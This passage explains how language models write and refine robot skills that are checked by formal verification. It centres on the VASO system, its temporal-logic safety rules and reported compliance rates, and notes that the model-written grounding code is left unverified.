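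Successful attempts are good for finding unnecessary conditions. If the model proposes that a skill needs five pieces of wood and the agent succeeds with two, the system can lower the requirement. Successful attempts are less useful for finding a missing condition that happened to be true in all of them.

The closest of these systems to a proof comes from Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, who use formal verification to improve skills for a wheeled robot and a drone. People supply the general safety rules, such as

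G(person observed → X stop)

G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so whenever the robot observes a person, it must stop at the next step. A language model writes the rest of the skill, including the skill's own goal, a template for plans, and code that connects terms such as "person observed" to the robot's sensors and commands.

A second language model uses the skill to write a plan. A model checker, a program that examines the possible sequences of states, then tests the plan against the rules. If the plan can break a rule, the checker produces a sequence that breaks it, and the first language model revises the skill, so the correction also affects later plans that use the skill.

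With fewer than 100 training examples, the plans reached 97.2% compliance with the formal rules. In a test of four finished skills on new tasks of the same kinds, safety scores ranged from 92% to 100%, and the robots completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

Like EBL's guarantee, this one is conditional, because it depends on the code that connects the logical terms to the robot, which the language model writes and nobody verifies. If this code defined "obstacle observed" as "the camera detects a chair", the checker could show that the robot never moves forward after observing an obstacle, but the robot could still drive into a box. Yang and colleagues also verify only skills that run one after another, so the method doesn't cover conflicts between skills that run at the same time.
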